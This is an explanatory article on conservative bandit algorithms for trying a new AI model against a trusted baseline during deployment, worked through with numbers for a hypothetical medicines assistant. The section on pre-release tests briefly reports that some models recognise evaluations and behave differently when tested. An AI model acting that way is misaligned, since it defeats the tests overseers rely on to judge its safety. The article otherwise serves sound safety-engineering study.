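# Testing new AI models safely against a trusted baseline during deployment

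## The problem of trying a new model when a trusted one is at hand

Testing a new AI model against a trusted baseline during deployment means letting the new model (the candidate) answer real requests while limiting how much worse the results can get than those of the model already in service (the baseline). Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the general problem since the 1950s, usually as the exploration–exploitation trade-off, which is the choice between using what works and trying something else to see if it works better. Newer work, most of it since 2016, lets an algorithm explore only as far as a stated guarantee about performance relative to the baseline allows.

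Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and reviewers find 80% of its answers acceptable. The company has also trained a candidate model whose rate is unknown and could be 90% or 50%. Over 1,000 requests, the current model, or baseline, produces about 800 acceptable answers. If the candidate's true rate is 90% and the company never tries it, the company gives up about 100 acceptable answers per 1,000 requests for as long as the assistant runs. If the true rate is 50% and the company switches everybody over at once, it loses about 300 acceptable answers in the first 1,000 requests.

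*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its web revenue at any point. Standard learning algorithms experiment wildly at the start, so the manager is afraid to use them, but without experiments Zonlex never finds the better page. Internet companies usually run a fixed trial on a slice of their traffic, which only partly solves the problem. When two options are close, telling them apart may take too long, and stopping early wastes the possible gain. For the medicines assistant, estimating the candidate's rate to within one percentage point takes about 6,000 of its answers. If the candidate gets a tenth of the traffic, the company has to wait for 60,000 requests, and a tenth of the users get the candidate during that time even if it is terrible.

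Harm can also end the experiment. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that violates safety constraints may have to go offline, and then nobody learns anything more from it.

### What tests before release leave open

Developers test new models before anyone depends on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most such evaluations cover too little, do not resemble real use and are easy to recognise as tests. Being recognisable is a problem because some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, a finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

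As a remedy, Williams and colleagues study simulated deployment. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, with identifying details removed, keep the opening of each and let the candidate model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists the method among the company's checks before release. The simulation is much closer to real use than a list of exam questions, but Williams and colleagues name several gaps. Past traffic does not contain the uses, tools and world events that arrive later. The graders have to be accurate. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Simulated replies also reach no users, so nobody learns whether a user would have followed the advice, complained or left.

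Extrapolation can close some of the gap in scale between testing and deployment. A model may look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a chosen bad behaviour. They find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and they use this to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. The method helps only with behaviours somebody has already thought to look for, so the company still has to put the candidate in front of users to discover others.

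### The terms, with numbers

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a language model is a policy whose actions are replies. When a user asks about mixing two common medicines, the baseline might reply in detail with probability 0.4 and otherwise refer the user to a pharmacist, while the candidate might reply in detail with probability 0.8. The company can compute these probabilities without sending users any replies. It can therefore reuse the baseline's records as evidence about the candidate by giving more weight to replies that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline would (importance weighting). In this example, a detailed reply would count double because the candidate is twice as likely to give one.

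Reward measures the good of one action, and loss measures the harm. An acceptable answer has a reward of 1 and any other answer has a reward of 0. The baseline gives an acceptable answer 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8. Loss is 1 when an answer contains advice that could injure the user and 0 otherwise. If the baseline gives one such answer in a hundred, its expected loss is 0.01. Reward and loss can change independently. For example, a refusal has a reward of 0 and a loss of 0, and a model can give a larger share of acceptable answers while its few bad ones become more dangerous.

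In a bandit problem, the decision-maker picks one option per round and sees only that option's reward. Here, each request is a round and the two models are the options. If the candidate answers 100 of 1,000 requests, the company sees how users respond to those 100 answers, but not how they would have responded to the candidate's answers to the other 900.

Regret is the total reward lost by not using the best option from the start. If the baseline averages a reward of 0.8 per request and the candidate averages 0.9, serving only the baseline produces a regret of 100 after a thousand requests and 200 after two thousand. Wu and colleagues count an algorithm as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than linearly. Regret to the baseline measures the loss relative to the baseline instead of the best option. Over a thousand requests, serving only a candidate that averages 0.5 produces a regret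 to the baseline of 300, while serving only one that averages 0.9 produces minus 100.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Suppose 85 of the candidate's first 100 answers are acceptable. The usual interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, so the candidate could still be worse than the baseline, at 0.80. With 850 acceptable answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.87, which leaves little doubt that the candidate is better. Many bandit algorithms pick the option whose interval has the highest upper end (the upper confidence bound, or UCB, rule). They would choose the candidate in both cases, since 0.92 and 0.87 are both above 0.80. This rule favours options with little data because their intervals are wider, which is good for learning but worrying in a medicines service.

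### Four forms of guarantee

Let rₜ be the expected reward of the model that answers request t, and let bₜ be the baseline's expected reward on the same request. In the example, bₜ is always 0.8.

The conservative constraint demands that total reward never fall below a fraction of the baseline's total:

r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × (b₁ + … + bₜ), for every t

The allowed shortfall α is 0.1 for Zonlex. With the same α, the assistant's running average must never fall below 0.72 acceptable answers per request. Each request that the baseline handles adds 0.08 to the budget, which is Wu and colleagues' term for the reserve above this floor. A candidate that averages 0.5 acceptable answers per request uses 0.22 of the budget each time.

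The per-round constraint makes the same demand of each request separately:

rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × bₜ, for every t

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) has a version with a fixed safety threshold, while *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses the fraction of the baseline shown here. Applying the constraint to every round is stricter, because earlier successes can't offset a later shortfall. The 2020 paper motivates this with clinical trials, where the experiment should not harm any single patient's health. The formula guarantees somewhat less, because it constrains only expected reward, and a patient can do badly on a therapy that is good on average. Randomising weakens the guarantee further. If the candidate is always wrong but the company sends it each request with probability only 0.1, every user still has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8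 = 0.72 before the draw. The constraint then holds in every round even though one user in ten gets a useless answer.

A fixed limit on regret to the baseline caps the total shortfall at a number C, however long the system runs:

(b₁ − r₁) + … + (bₜ − rₜ) ≤ C, for every t

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, call this property baseline safety and let the cap grow slowly, with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. If C is fixed at 20 acceptable answers, the assistant may be 20 answers behind the baseline after 100,000 requests, whereas the conservative constraint with α = 0.1 would allow 8,000. Before request 250, however, the fixed limit is the looser of the two. A fixed limit can also prevent the algorithm from discovering a better option, because it leaves little room to try alternatives to the baseline. Lattimore (2015),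 in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, proved that a bandit algorithm with constant worst-case regret to one option must accept worst-case regret to every other option that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Later work avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline itself tries every option from time to time.

The risk limit sets a ceiling on expected harm per action:

E[ℓ(X, A)] ≤ ρ

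Here X is a request, A the reply and ℓ the loss. With ρ = 0.02, at most two replies in a hundred may be dangerous on average. Prinster and colleagues use this form, which does not include the baseline's reward.

Many proofs allow a failure probability δ. Wu and colleagues show that their algorithm meets the conservative constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, so if δ = 0.05, up to one deployment in twenty may violate it.

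### One sequence under all four

Suppose the candidate gets every question wrong, which the company cannot know yet, and the system serves the baseline nine times and then the candidate once. Total expected reward is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. The conservative constraint requires 10 × 0.72 = 7.2, so the system meets it exactly. The system breaks the per-round constraint at the tenth request, where the expected reward is 0 and the floor is 0.72. It stays far inside the fixed limit, because its total shortfall from the baseline is 0.8 and the limit allows 20. It meets the risk limit if the candidate declines to answer, which has a loss of 0, but not if the candidate gives dangerous advice, which has a loss of 1, fifty times the ceiling.

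If the candidate's reply comes first instead of tenth, the total after ten requests is the same, but the system violates the conservative constraint from the first request through the ninth. Repeating the original order, with the candidate answering every tenth request, satisfies the conservative constraint forever but exceeds the fixed limit at request 260, when the shortfall reaches 26 × 0.8 = 20.8.

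A candidate that earns more reward than the baseline can also be unsafe. One that gives acceptable answers 95% of the time and dangerous advice the other 5% beats the baseline on reward in every round. It therefore passes every test that compares rewards, but its expected loss is 0.05, above the ceiling of 0.02.

### What can be uncertain about the baseline

In practice, the 80% figure used so far is an estimate. If reviewers rated 500 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.765 to 0.835, and the floor of the conservative constraint could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.75. This is a baseline of unknown value, which means the company accepts it as the standard without having measured its average reward exactly. The problem is mostly a minor one. The baseline is already running, so the company can collect more ratings, and with 50,000 rated answers the margin of error shrinks to about a third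 of a percentage point. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) treats a good estimate of the baseline's reward as often available for this sort of reason, and also covers the case where it is missing. Wu and colleagues proved that their algorithm keeps the same order of regret when it has to learn the baseline's mean as it runs.

Doubt about the baseline's safety is a more serious problem. Suppose a pharmacist goes through the records, finds dangerous interactions that the reviewers overlooked, and puts the baseline's true expected loss at 0.05. The constraints on reward still hold, but they now guarantee only that the system will do about as well as one that endangers one user in twenty. The company also loses its fallback for meeting the risk limit, because returning fully to the baseline would exceed the limit of 0.02. Prinster and colleagues start from a default policy that the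 operator knows from past experience to control the risk. Without that knowledge, their guarantee has no basis. Further measurement would show the company precisely how unsafe its baseline is, but would not give it anything safer to deploy.

When harms are rare, the two problems occur together. If reviewers find no dangerous answers among 3,000 from the baseline, its true rate could still be as high as one per thousand, at 95% confidence. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a dangerous answer would do.

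### Harms that average out and harms that do not

The conservative constraint allows a useless answer if nine decent ones make up for it. This is sensible for clicks on Zonlex's landing page, where revenue from different visitors adds up, but it makes no sense for questions about an overdose, because good answers to nine users do not help the tenth.

The risk limit is also an average. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, with a loss of 1, adds 0.0000001 to the expected loss, which is negligible next to a ceiling of 0.02. Yet a service with 100 million conversations should expect about ten such failures. The company could assign catastrophes a much larger loss, but someone would have to choose the number, and the guarantee that Prinster and colleagues prove requires the loss to have an upper bound.

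Returning to the baseline does not always repair the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, switching back to the baseline policy may not immediately start rebuilding the budget. For example, a customer who left after bad advice will not receive the good answers that follow.

Evidence of harm can also arrive late. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls the harm that builds up between a bad decision and the first evidence of it "hidden debt". If reports on the medicines assistant arrive 500 requests late and the candidate answers one request in ten, about fifty people will have received its answers before the company sees the first report. If half of the candidate's answers are acceptable, that means about 15 fewer acceptable answers than the trusted model would have given, a loss the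 company can plan for. But if one of the fifty answers leads to an overdose, stopping the trial when the report arrives is too late to help that user.

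## Conservative UCB, the basic method

Wu and colleagues designed Conservative UCB for Zonlex, the imaginary company that may lose at most 10% of its web revenue at any point. The algorithm puts a safety test in front of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Yang, Wu and colleagues note in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the follow-up papers all use this template.

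Zonlex uses one landing page, the baseline, and has K alternatives. Each page has a fixed average reward per visit between 0 and 1. We first assume that the baseline's average, μ₀, is known from long use.

### How UCB explores

Ordinary UCB plays the option whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. If that option is good, playing it gives a high reward. If not, repeated trials narrow the interval and lower its upper end until UCB switches to another option.

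After s trials, the interval extends √(ψ/s) to either side of the observed average, where ψ grows very slowly with s. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the baseline has a mean of 0.5 and the four alternatives have means of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With their formula for ψ and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the margin is about 0.42 after 100 trials and 0.13 after 1,000. The usual 95% interval for 100 click-or-no-click trials has a margin of only 0.1. UCB's intervals are wider because they must contain the true means of all the options in every round at once, and because the formula allows for noisier rewards than clicks.

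At Zonlex, UCB would send the first visitors to untested pages, and it would keep doing so for a long time if the pages' results were hard to tell apart.

### The budget and the safety test

The budget is the expected reward earned so far minus the minimum that the constraint demands:

budget after t rounds = (sum of the means of the options played) − (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the minimum rises by 0.45 per round. A baseline round earns 0.5, so it adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown page might earn nothing, and trying it would then lower the budget by 0.45. Nine baseline rounds therefore build up enough budget for one trial. This number is (1 − α)/α, which does not depend on how good the baseline is, so it is the same for the medicines assistant. With α = 0.01, it would take 99 baseline rounds.

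The company cannot compute the true budget, because it does not know the alternatives' means. Conservative UCB works with a lower bound instead. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every alternative and picks the option with the highest upper end, exactly as UCB would.
2. It computes the lowest plausible budget after playing that option. Every past baseline round counts as 0.5, every past trial of an alternative counts as the lower end of that alternative's current interval (or zero, if the lower end is negative), and the proposed trial counts in the same way. From this total it subtracts 0.45 for each round, including the present one.
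3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the option. If the result is negative, it plays the baseline.

In the first round the result is −0.45, so Zonlex shows the old page. In the tenth, the nine baseline rounds count for 4.5, the proposed trial counts for 0 and the minimum is 4.5. The result is zero, so Zonlex shows the first new page to a visitor. One visit gives almost no information about a page, so even if the visitor clicks, the lower end of the interval stays at zero. The algorithm then needs nine more baseline rounds before the second trial, in round 20.

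The algorithm tries an alternative in one round in ten until the lower end of some alternative's confidence interval rises above zero. If the best page's observed average is exactly 0.6, this takes 48 trials of that page. UCB will have tried each of the worse pages about 26 times by then, so this happens after roughly 130 trials of alternatives, or 1,300 rounds. After about 790 trials of the best page, the lower end of its interval passes 0.45, and further trials of it no longer use up any budget. The algorithm also revalues all earlier trials of that page at the new lower end, which cancels the shortfall they had seemed to cause.

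If every interval contains the true mean, the computed figure can't be higher than the true budget, so no trial can make the true budget negative, and baseline rounds only increase it. All the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the constraint holds with at least that probability. A company that wants the constraint to hold for the expected total, including the cases where an interval is wrong, can run the algorithm with δ = 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and a slightly smaller allowed shortfall, (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the allowed shortfall is 0.0999 instead of 0.1.

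### What the caution costs

Let Δᵢ be the difference between the best option's mean and option i's mean, and let Δ₀ be the same gap for the baseline. L is the value of ψ at round n, about 18 in the simulated case. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after n rounds is at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) × Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

The first sum covers the alternatives that are worse than the best option, and the second covers all K alternatives. In the worst case over all possible means, the whole expression is of order

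√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

Ordinary UCB already has regret of order √(nKL). The constraint adds the second term, which grows only as fast as L, roughly with the logarithm of n or slower. The added regret per round therefore falls towards zero over a long enough run.

For the simulated means with α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, though, the detailed regret bound is about 6,500, while showing everybody the old page would have a regret of only 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. The bound becomes lower than the regret of never experimenting only at around 70,000 rounds. It is good evidence that the method is sound in the long run, but it is not a useful forecast for a manager with 10,000 visitors.

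The proof counts the rounds spent on each kind of option. UCB plays a poor alternative only while the upper end of that alternative's confidence interval is at least as high as the best option's mean. If the intervals contain the true means, this can happen at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times. Multiplying this count by the loss per trial, Δᵢ, gives the terms of the first sum.

For the baseline, the proof uses the last round in which the algorithm fell back on it. The safety test must have failed in that round, so the budget built up by the baseline rounds, αμ₀ for each, was smaller than the apparent shortfall from the trials plus at most one round's worth. The proof then has to show that this apparent shortfall can't grow forever. For a poor alternative it can't, because the number of trials is limited. For an alternative above the minimum of 0.45, the real surplus grows in proportion to the number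 of trials, while the allowance for uncertainty grows only with its square root, so the surplus eventually exceeds the allowance. The best page earns 0.15 more than the minimum on each trial, and its apparent shortfall peaks at about 30 after 200 trials. About 600 baseline rounds build up enough budget to cover that peak, at a regret of 60.

The formula also shows when caution adds little regret. If the baseline is close to the best option, a clearly bad alternative contributes little to the last sum. This is because UCB drops it quickly, and the baseline rounds needed to offset its trials lose little reward. The best alternative always contributes 6L/(αμ₀), however close the baseline is.

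### Saving up first

A more obvious approach is what Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. Zonlex shows the old page until it has saved enough to cover the worst regret UCB could produce in the remaining time, then runs UCB without any test. UCB's worst regret is of order √(Kn), ignoring logarithms, and each baseline round saves αμ₀, so the saving phase lasts about √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds. With K = 4 and αμ₀ = 0.05, that is 4,000 rounds when n = 10,000 and 40,000 when n is a million.

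If the baseline is clearly worse than the best page, the company loses reward in each of those rounds. The constraint therefore multiplies BudgetFirst's regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here. With Conservative UCB, the constraint only adds a term that barely grows with n. BudgetFirst also requires the company to fix the number of rounds beforehand.

Yang and colleagues found that much of this penalty came from a loose analysis. In the original analysis, the saving phase is long enough to cover UCB's regret over the whole run, but UCB also collects reward while it explores. After t rounds of exploration, its shortfall relative to the minimum is at most about √(Kt) − (αμ₀ + Δ₀)t. The first term dominates early and the second later, so the shortfall has a maximum that does not depend on n. A saving phase of order K/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) is therefore enough. In the simulated case this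 is about 530 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, and it stays at 530 even if the run lasts a million rounds.

Zonlex can compute the length of the phase only if it knows Δ₀, the amount by which the best page beats the old one. If it knew that, it would have much less reason to experiment. When Δ₀ is unknown, Yang and colleagues return to a running test like the one in Conservative UCB and get the same order of regret.

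### How cheap caution could possibly be

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which applies to every algorithm that satisfies the constraint, however clever. If an algorithm's expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n whatever the alternatives' means are, then for some set of means its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)

Here e is about 2.718, so 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The proof uses normally distributed rewards with variance 1. It also requires μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to both be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + ½), which rules out baselines very close to 0 or 1. A baseline of 0.5 meets this condition in both cases below.

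| K = 4, n = 10,000, μ₀ = 0.5 | Term from the constraint | Term from learning in general | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 1.6 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| α = 0.001 | 155 | 27.9 | 155 |

With a 10% allowance (α = 0.1), the constraint does not raise the lower bound. The term from the constraint is the larger one only when α is below about 0.0056.

The case α = 0.001 shows why a tight constraint forces high regret. Over 10,000 rounds it allows a total shortfall of 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5. Suppose all four alternatives have a mean of 0.3. An algorithm would still have to try each one more than 6.25 times on average to keep its regret below 155 in every world where one of them has a mean of 0.7 instead. That makes more than 25 trials, each losing 0.2 relative to the baseline, so the total shortfall would exceed 5. An algorithm that respects the constraint therefore explores too little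 to find the much better page quickly in at least one of those worlds, and its regret there is at least 155.

The lower bound matches the worst-case order of Conservative UCB's regret up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Its proof uses the constraint only at the last round, so enforcing the constraint only at the end would not give a better worst-case guarantee.

Yang and colleagues later refined the term from the constraint to KΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), again up to constants, and their algorithm matches it up to logarithmic factors. The refined term is smaller when the baseline is closer to the best option. With α = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the older expression K/(αμ₀) is 80 regardless of Δ₀. The refined one is 53 if the best page beats the baseline by 0.1, and 13 if it does so by 0.01.

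### When nobody has measured the baseline

So far the algorithm has used the baseline's exact value, μ₀. When this value is unknown, Wu and colleagues give the baseline a confidence interval like every other option and rewrite the test.

The rewriting matters because μ₀ appears twice in the budget, once in what the baseline rounds earned and once in the minimum. Suppose the proposed trial would make 1,000 rounds in all, 850 of them with the baseline, and the interval for μ₀ runs from 0.45 to 0.55. A clumsy test would value the 850 rounds at 0.45 and set the minimum at 900 × 0.55, for a deficit of 112.5. This treats one unknown number as if it could be low and high at the same time. Wu and colleagues combine the two terms first:

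(number of baseline rounds − (1 − α)t) × μ₀ = (850 − 900) × μ₀ = −50 × μ₀

The deficit is largest if μ₀ is at the upper end of its interval, so the test uses 0.55 and gets a deficit of 27.5. The 150 trials of alternatives then have to make up that deficit at the lower ends of their intervals, which takes an average of about 0.18 per trial.

If the baseline has had at least 900 of the 1,000 rounds, the number in brackets is zero or positive, and uncertainty about μ₀ doesn't matter. The baseline rounds alone have earned at least 900 × μ₀, which is the minimum. Giving the alternatives at most a share α of the rounds is therefore safe for any value of μ₀. Zonlex could run an ordinary 10% trial without measuring anything, as long as the new pages' share of visitors so far never exceeds 10%. Assigning each visitor to a new page with probability 0.1 could break this limit, because the first visitor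 might get a new page.

This argument holds only if rewards cannot be negative. If a new page lost 1 per visit on average, nine baseline rounds and one trial would earn 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, below the minimum of 4.5.

If the algorithm learns μ₀ along the way, the constant in the last term of the regret bound rises from 6 to 7, but the bound's order stays the same. The bound changes so little because the algorithm also measures the baseline in the rounds it plays to build up the budget. If it has played the baseline more than 4L/Δ₀² times, the margin on μ₀ is at most half of Δ₀, which is small enough for the test. If it has played the baseline less often, those rounds can't have added more regret than the trials of any other inferior option.

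The constraint guarantees little if the baseline is bad. If only 40% of the medicines assistant's answers are acceptable, the constraint with α = 0.1 guarantees only 36%. The regret bound implies that the system will move towards the best option in the long run, but this helps only if one of the alternatives is good.

### The simulations

Wu and colleagues ran two experiments with the five means given above, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. In one, they fixed the length at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB's regret grew relative to UCB's as the constraint became tighter. In the other, they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the length, and Conservative UCB did nearly as well as UCB when there were enough rounds. The version that had to learn μ₀ did only slightly worse than the version given it. BudgetFirst had to build up a large budget before it could explore.

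Wu and colleagues also ran Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore's paper on favouring one option over the others. The user sets a regret allowance Bᵢ for each option. Like UCB, the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's observed average and plays the option with the highest total. It also subtracts Bᵢ/n, where n is the number of rounds, and gives larger bonuses to options with smaller allowances. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, their settings give allowances of about 143 for the baseline and 280 for each alternative. After 100 trials of each, the baseline's total is about 0.09 higher than that of an alternative with the same observed average.

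Unbalanced MOSS had very good expected regret, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. It has no running test, and an option without data gets an unlimited bonus, so the algorithm starts by trying every page once. If a page with a mean of 0.4 comes first, the total after one round is 0.4, below the minimum of 0.45. The algorithm also requires both μ₀ and the number of rounds in advance. Lattimore's theorem only bounds its regret to the baseline at 252 times its allowance. That is about 36,000 here, more than any algorithm could lose in 10,000 rounds, so the evidence for its good performance at this length comes from the simulation.

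Conservative UCB does worse than plain UCB partly because it has to explore late and partly because it underestimates its budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, separated the two effects by simulating a version that was given the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as plain UCB's, while the real Conservative UCB did much worse. In their simulation, then, the constraint itself added very little regret, and most of the increase came from the loose lower bounds in the test.

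To fix this, Garcelon and colleagues add up the reward that past trials actually earned and subtract one margin for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic value for every trial. They also change what happens when UCB's first choice fails the test. Conservative UCB then plays the baseline, although another alternative might pass. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the option with the highest lower end of its interval, which is never worse than the baseline when the intervals contain the true values, but they argued that this improves the regret by a constant factor at most. Garcelon and colleagues choose the option with the highest upper end among those that pass, because the algorithm learns more from it. They also consider a manager who checks the results only every few days, and prove that less frequent checks reduce the effect of the constraint on regret.

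### Actual revenue and preferences

Conservative UCB requires only the expected total reward to meet the minimum, but Zonlex pays its bills from actual revenue, which a run of bad luck can push below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) applies the constraint to the reward actually received. Its algorithm allows the next trial only if the money already received would still cover the minimum even if that trial earned nothing.

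This often allows more exploration, even though it sounds stricter. Suppose the baseline gives a reward of exactly 0.5 each round and the trial in round 10 gives 1. The total is then 5.5 and the minimum for round 11 is 4.95, so a second trial can follow at once. Conservative UCB would wait until round 20. The guarantee holds with certainty, without any δ, and the extra regret does not grow with the number of rounds. In simulations by Du and colleagues with 24 to 144 options and 50 runs per setting, their algorithm had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the baseline less.

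This certainty requires a baseline whose reward is constant or always lies within a known range above zero. A bank deposit meets this condition, and perhaps a page's daily revenue does too. The medicines assistant does not, because one baseline answer in five earns nothing. If the first answer is bad, the total reward is 0, below the required minimum of 0.72, so even a company that never tried the candidate would break this version of the constraint.

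Developers of language models often don't have rewards to add up. Instead, they show a user two replies and record which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) explains why the budget test fails on such data. Comparisons reveal only differences in quality. If every reply were worse by the same amount, users would make the same choices, so no number of comparisons can establish a useful lower bound on total quality. The paper proves that an existing budget test, applied unchanged, can lead to regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the baseline's quality is known exactly. Falling back on the baseline is also useless for learning, because when it is compared with itself, either reply is equally likely to win.

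Deb and colleagues score each reply by its probability of beating the best available reply, which depends only on differences between replies. They apply the constraint to the total of these scores. When the test fails, their algorithm shows the baseline's reply next to the promising alternative that would provide the most information. In simulations on synthetic data, their algorithms met the constraint in every round, while the unconstrained versions broke it early in nearly all settings.

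Each pair of replies gets the score of its better reply, so any pair that includes the baseline's reply is safe by definition. That is reasonable for film recommendations, where a user ignores the worse suggestion. But a user who asks about an overdose and sees one sound reply and one dangerous one has to tell them apart, and under the constraint that pair still counts as at least as good as the baseline alone.

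## Conservative bandits when requests differ

Conservative UCB assumes each page has a single average reward across all visitors. But the medicines assistant gets requests that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose three quarters of them are routine questions, where 90% of the baseline's answers are acceptable, and one quarter are about interactions between medicines, where only 50% are. The overall rate is still 80%. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm receives a description of the request (the context) before it chooses, and the baseline's expected reward bₜ varies from request to request.

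Few requests repeat exactly, so the algorithm can't measure an average for each one and needs a model that applies evidence from one request to others. The usual choice is a linear model, which describes each possible reply to a request by d numbers, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The weights are unknown but the same for every request.

Suppose the company can set the level of detail in a reply anywhere from 0 to 1, and the baseline always uses 0.2. A model with three features could then be

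expected reward = θ₁ + θ₂ × interaction + θ₃ × detail

where "interaction" is 1 for an interaction question and 0 for a routine one. Weights of 0.875, −0.4 and 0.125 give the baseline's rates of 0.9 and 0.5. If the company tries a detail level of 0.6 on routine questions and 95% of the answers turn out acceptable, the model attributes the extra five points to detail. It then predicts 55% for interaction questions, before anybody has received a detailed answer to one.

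### How CLUCB decides

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* combines this model with the budget test of Conservative UCB. Its algorithm, CLUCB, takes the baseline's expected reward on each request as known. For every request it does the following:

1. It estimates the weights from past trials by least squares, with a small penalty λ on large weights. Around the estimate θ̂ it draws a confidence set, which contains the true weights in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.
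2. For each available reply, it computes the highest reward that any weights in the set would give, and it picks the reply with the highest result (the optimistic action).
3. It finds the weights in the set under which the past trials and the proposed one would have earned the least in total, and adds the known reward from the baseline rounds. If the sum is at least (1 − α) × (b₁ + … + bₜ), it sends the optimistic reply. Otherwise it sends the baseline's.

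The confidence set consists of all weights θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where β = σ√(d log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + B√λ

Here m is the number of trials so far, σ measures the noise in the rewards, and D and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. The matrix V is λ times the identity plus the sum, over past trials, of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose. The set is an ellipsoid, thin in directions the trials have covered and wide in the others.

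In a linear model, the safety check applies one set of weights to all the trials. Weights that make detailed replies look bad may make brief ones look good, so the worst total is usually milder than the sum of the separate worst cases. Conservative UCB, by contrast, has to value each page at its own lower limit because the pages' averages are unrelated.

The start can be slower, though, because before any trial the set contains every weight vector up to length B, including some that predict negative rewards. At α = 0.1, the first trial may therefore have to wait for more than nine baseline rounds. Garcelon and colleagues count a negative prediction for the next reply as zero.

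### Why the cost of caution stops growing

As with Conservative UCB, the proof compares the savings with the apparent shortfall at the last failed check, here after m trials. Let r be the baseline's lowest expected reward on any request, and Δ the least by which the best reply beats the baseline's. Each baseline round saves at least αr, and the apparent shortfall is at most about

c × √m × log m − (Δ + αr) × m

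where c depends on the number of features and the noise. In the example, full detail beats the baseline by 0.1 on every request, and αr = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With c = 3 and leaving out the logarithm, the shortfall peaks at 15 after 100 trials and is gone after 400. Covering the peak takes 15/0.05 = 300 baseline rounds, whether the assistant handles ten thousand requests or ten million.

With all its constants, the proof limits the number of baseline rounds to

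1 + 114d²(B√λ + σ)²/(αr(Δ + αr)) × [log(64d(B√λ + σ)D/(√(λδ)(Δ + αr)))]²

For a fixed δ, CLUCB's extra regret does not depend on the length of the run. The logarithm in Conservative UCB's extra regret came from the total number of rounds, while CLUCB's proof depends only on the number of trials before the last failed check, which is bounded. Du and colleagues point out that CLUCB's extra regret does grow logarithmically with the number of rounds if the operator follows the common practice of setting δ to one over that number.

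The constant is so large that, for the three-feature example with λ = 1, B = 1.2, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows about 37 million baseline rounds. This proves that the number of baseline rounds is finite, but the limit is too high for a company to use in planning.

The simulations are more encouraging. They used 100 actions with four features each, with the tenth-best action as the baseline, and averaged 1,000 runs of up to 40,000 rounds. CLUCB began with the baseline's regret and then approached that of the unconstrained linear UCB algorithm, sooner when α was larger. In the first 1,000 rounds it never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained algorithm often did, especially when α was small. However, every round offered the same 100 actions with the same features, so the simulations tested learning across actions but not across different requests.

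### When the baseline's reward is unknown

CLUCB2 handles a baseline of unknown value. As in Wu and colleagues' test, most of the baseline's own reward cancels out of the constraint, which becomes

reward from trials + α × (reward from baseline rounds) ≥ (1 − α) × (what the baseline would have earned on the trial requests)

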